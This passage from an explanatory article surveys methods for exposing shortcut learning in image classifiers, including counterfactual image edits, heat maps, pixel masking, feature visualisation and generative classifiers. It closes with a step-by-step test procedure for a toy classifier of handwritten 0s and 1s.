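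The clearest case in trained networks involves playing cards instead of digits. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) trained networks to identify cards, using only a total calculated from the cards' values as the label. The 3 of clubs and the 2 of spades were both worth 6, so a network could confuse them without affecting the total. Over five runs, accuracy on the total converged to the same value, but accuracy on the cards settled at widely different values.

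### Editing the image

The most direct way to distinguish rules is to change an image and see whether the label changes. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, did this with MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit. A simple CNN reached almost 100% accuracy on training and test images. They then changed each background to the next digit's colour and left the strokes alone. They report a 100% frequency of label changes caused by the background in every class.

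That figure probably means that the label changed for every image, but it could instead be the background's share of all the label changes found, since some of their other tables report each part's share. They edited only the background here, so its share would be 100% even if just a few labels had changed.

A heat map of the most influential pixels is less informative. Hinns and Martens point out that it would probably highlight the background but wouldn't show that the colour mattered. For 0 and 1, the highlighted location also wouldn't distinguish rule A from rule C, because both depend on the centre of a 1.

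Heat maps can also miss evidence from absent ink. One common method multiplies each pixel's brightness by the gradient of the score, which for rule B is the pixel's weight. On a blank image, the brightness is zero everywhere, so the map is empty even though the classifier gives the label "1" a probability of 0.92.

Edits separate the three rules more clearly:

- Darkening the centre of the 1 changes the label under rules A and C but not under B.
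- Lighting the centre of the 0 changes the label only under rule A.
- Adding three lit pixels at the sides of the 1 leaves its label unchanged under rule B, but a fourth changes it to "0".

The results depend on which parts the experimenter edits and how. In another test, Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10% of the horse photographs used to train a classifier of horses and zebras. Removing a watermark changed the label in only 1.2% of all training images, while blurring trees changed it in 5.3%. But among images in which their software found a watermark, removing it changed the label in 24.5%, the highest rate for any common feature. Researchers can therefore easily miss a shortcut that appears in few images unless they count label changes among only the images that contain it.

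*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) makes heat maps more systematic by ranking image regions over a whole test set. It compares a network's ranking with those of two other networks, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected cue. This can locate cues in medical scans that people can't see. The method would be less useful for 0 and 1, because the suspected cue and the stroke occupy the same pixels.

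Editing the input is usually better than editing a late layer of the network. In *Inference Dynamics* (2026), Wang and Lu made a copy of each photograph with a cue removed. When the network processed the original, they replaced its activity at the cue's location with the activity produced by the copy. In early layers this largely undid the cue's effect on the prediction, but in later layers it often didn't, because the effect had spread to other locations.

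### Keeping only a few pixels

Another method removes as much of the image as possible without changing the network's answer. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) repeatedly masked the pixels that least affected a network's confidence. They used photographs from CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet rather than digits.

A ResNet-18 trained on complete CIFAR-10 images was about 95% accurate both on complete images and on images reduced to the 5% of pixels that the search selected. With a random 5% of the pixels, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing. Four people shown the selected pixels identified 19.2% of the images, while people shown complete images identify roughly 94%.

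The selected pixels depended heavily on the network. A second ResNet-18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first network's reduced images correctly, so the two networks had learned to rely on different patterns.

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks only on the reduced images, and these networks reached about 95% accuracy on reduced test images. The researchers conclude that the remaining pixels contain real patterns in the dataset. This may be too strong, because the search kept the pixels that best supported the first network's label. The positions of those pixels could therefore reveal the label to the new network, whatever their colours.

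The method distinguishes all three rules on the grid if masking turns pixels dark. The smallest set of pixels that keeps the label "1" is the centre for rule A, no pixels for rule B and the whole stroke for rule C.

The result depends on the values used to fill the masked pixels, though. If each masked pixel instead takes its average value over the two digits, a fully masked image scores exactly zero under rule B, and revealing just the lit centre or any one dark side pixel is enough for the label "1". Researchers who report a small set of sufficient pixels should therefore repeat the test with more than one filling.

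### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation first suggested the template and its opposite in Casper's puzzle, but ablation was needed to confirm what the two groups of units did. The picture alone can mislead. After long training, the template on the grid has positive weights only in the middle column, so the highest-scoring image is a perfect 1, but the template still labels a single dot and a blank image "1".

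*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone could also falsify these pictures deliberately. The researchers built a circuit into a network trained on ImageNet, with a detector that distinguished photographs from the artificial images produced during visualisation. The altered unit behaved like the original on photographs, but during visualisation the circuit switched to a different unit, whose preferred image the researchers could choose, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

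A second method, applied to a ResNet-50, made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy.

There is reason for caution with unaltered networks too. In roughly the first two thirds of a network's layers, photographs of a class produced activity no more similar to that of the picture computed for the class than photographs of other classes did.

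The researchers also proved a general limit. Suppose a visualisation shows the two images on which a unit's activity $f$ is highest and lowest, together with the two values. Whatever method someone uses to predict the unit's activity on other images, there is a function with the same two images and values for which the prediction is wrong somewhere by at least

$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

Always guessing the midpoint does at least as well as this. The limit applies to neural networks in general. Even for a single weighted sum of several pixels, the two images do not guarantee accurate predictions, because they show each weight's sign but not its size.

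These are worst cases, and the researchers say they do not regard feature visualisation as a dead end. It can still suggest a rule for another experiment to test.

### Training a network to give better explanations

If heat maps show what a network uses, training it to produce better ones might change its behaviour. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* with pictures of clothing placed on photographs. They added one of three cues to the training images: a coloured square in a corner, a background related to the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the shifted test set, they assigned the cues at random.

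Two of their methods penalised heat maps that fell outside the clothing or failed to match its outline. These methods increased the share of the heat map on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the shifted test set by at most 1.6 points. A third method also trained the network on images showing only the clothing, and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. All these gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the shifted test set.

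To check what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested them on images that contained only the clothing or only the cue. Training on the clothing alone most consistently shifted networks away from the cue when the cue was a square or a strongly predictive background. This training helped less with the colour cast, which also covered the clothing.

Restricting the heat map to the strokes would still allow a network to recognise a 1 by its bright centre alone, because the centre is part of the stroke. It would also penalise the network for using the dark hole in a 0, which is part of what makes the shape a ring. A heat map confined to the strokes would therefore be poor evidence that the network had stopped using the shortcut.

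### Classifiers that model the whole image

A different approach is to change what the classifier has to learn. Most networks estimate the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier instead estimates how probable the image is for each label, written $p(x\mid y)$, and chooses

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\, p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) trained generative classifiers on four image datasets and one text dataset. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise added to an image. The classifier adds noise to a test image, predicts that noise once for each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest average error.

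The table compares their percentage accuracy with that of standard classifiers. Depending on the dataset, the shifted score is the accuracy on either the group of test examples with the worst results or data from a new source.

| Dataset | Ordinary, standard | Ordinary, generative | Shifted, standard | Shifted, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on backgrounds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
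| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better on all five shifted tests but worse on two of the ordinary ones. On CelebA, a simpler method that balanced the classes scored 68.9% on the shifted test, almost matching the generative classifier.

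Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the generative classifiers' advantage to the training signal, which fades for a standard classifier once a shortcut works, whereas a generative classifier must still account for the rest of the image. In the text experiment, the standard model's gradients on typical examples soon shrank almost to zero, but the generative model's did not. The diffusion model used for images had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million in a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, and in the text experiment the generative model was the smaller one.

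A model that must account for the whole image has a reason to reject the negative of a 0 as a 1, because most of the stroke is missing. Whether it does so depends on how it makes its choice. On the 3 × 3 grid, suppose a simple generative model expects each pixel to match the digit, with an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If an image differs from the 0 in $d_0$ pixels and from the 1 in $d_1$, then

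$$\log\frac{p(x\mid 1)}{p(x\mid 0)} = (d_0-d_1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}, \qquad d_0-d_1 = 2(w\cdot x+2.5).$$

The last expression is twice the score of rule B, so this generative classifier gives every image of lit and dark pixels the same label as rule B does if the two digits are equally common and $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The negative 0 differs from the 0 in nine pixels and from the 1 in two, so the classifier labels it "1", with the same odds it gives a real 1.

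With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $p(x\mid 1)$ is about 9,800 times smaller for the negative 0 than for the real 1. A classifier could use this difference to reject the negative 0, but only if it doesn't have to choose between "0" and "1".

Li, Kumar and Pathak did not test their classifiers on MNIST or on negatives, and the classifiers always choose a label. They consider diffusion classifiers too slow for practical use at present. In a simplified setting with artificial data, they found that a generative classifier did worse than a standard one on both ordinary and shifted data when the intended feature varied too much. Handwritten strokes vary a good deal, so it isn't obvious whether digits would resemble this case.

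### A test procedure for 0 and 1

Khanzadeh and colleagues automated the search for useful edits. Their procedure starts with every candidate rule that fits the ordinary data and finds the smallest edit for which at least two of the rules predict different outputs. It then runs the network on the edited image, discards the rules whose predictions don't match the network's output, and repeats until no permitted edit can separate the remaining rules.

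In their main test, this took 13.6 edits per image on average. The total size of the edits was 4.0 on their scale, compared with 33.9 for random edits. The remaining rules are guaranteed to predict the network's behaviour on all permitted edits, within a small tolerance, but only if the network's actual rule was among the initial candidates.

For a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s, the tests could go in this order:

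1. **Decide on the intended answers.** Settle in advance whether a dark line on a bright background is a 1. A blank image has no correct label, so use it to distinguish rules and not to measure accuracy.

2. **Train several copies.** Start each from different random weights and measure its accuracy on the ordinary test set. Test every copy separately from then on, because copies with equal accuracy may have learned different rules.

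3. **List the candidate rules.** Include at least the bright middle, the missing ring, the total amount of ink and the bright upright line. Write down the label each rule would give to each proposed edit, and drop any edit on which all the rules agree. With $m$ distinct rules and two possible labels, at least $\log_2 m$ edits are needed in the worst case.

4. **Start with edits that people can still read.** Put a small dot in the hole of a 0, cut a gap in the middle of a 1, and move a 1 sideways by more than the width of its stroke. A reader would still recognise the digits, so a changed label is more clearly a mistake than it would be on a stranger image.

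5. **Test negatives in two versions.** Reverse the whole image in one version, and only the central box around the digit in the other. If the results differ, the bright margin is affecting the answer. Report the results for 0s and 1s separately, since a classifier that labels every negative "0" would still be right about half the time.

6. **Add control edits.** Put the same dot outside the ring of the 0. If the label changes as often as it does with a dot in the hole, the network may be responding to extra ink anywhere.

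7. **Try random edits.** Compare the network's answers with those of the surviving rule on edits that nobody chose for a reason. If the rule is wrong on a share $\rho$ of possible edits, about $\ln(1/\beta)/\rho$ random ones will expose it with probability $1-\beta$. That is 60 edits for a 5% error rate and 95% confidence. In one of Khanzadeh and colleagues' tests, none of the candidate rules matched the network, yet 97% of the searches ended with a false guarantee. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of these.

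8. **Look inside the network.** Use heat maps and feature visualisation to find units that might carry out the surviving rule, then replace those units' activity with their activity on other images. If the rule is right, it should predict which labels change.

9. **Keep some edits out of any retraining.** If the network has learned a shortcut and edited images go into the training set to remove it, test the new network on kinds of edit that it has not seen. Hosseini and colleagues' networks, trained on the negatives of nine digits, often failed on the negatives of the tenth.
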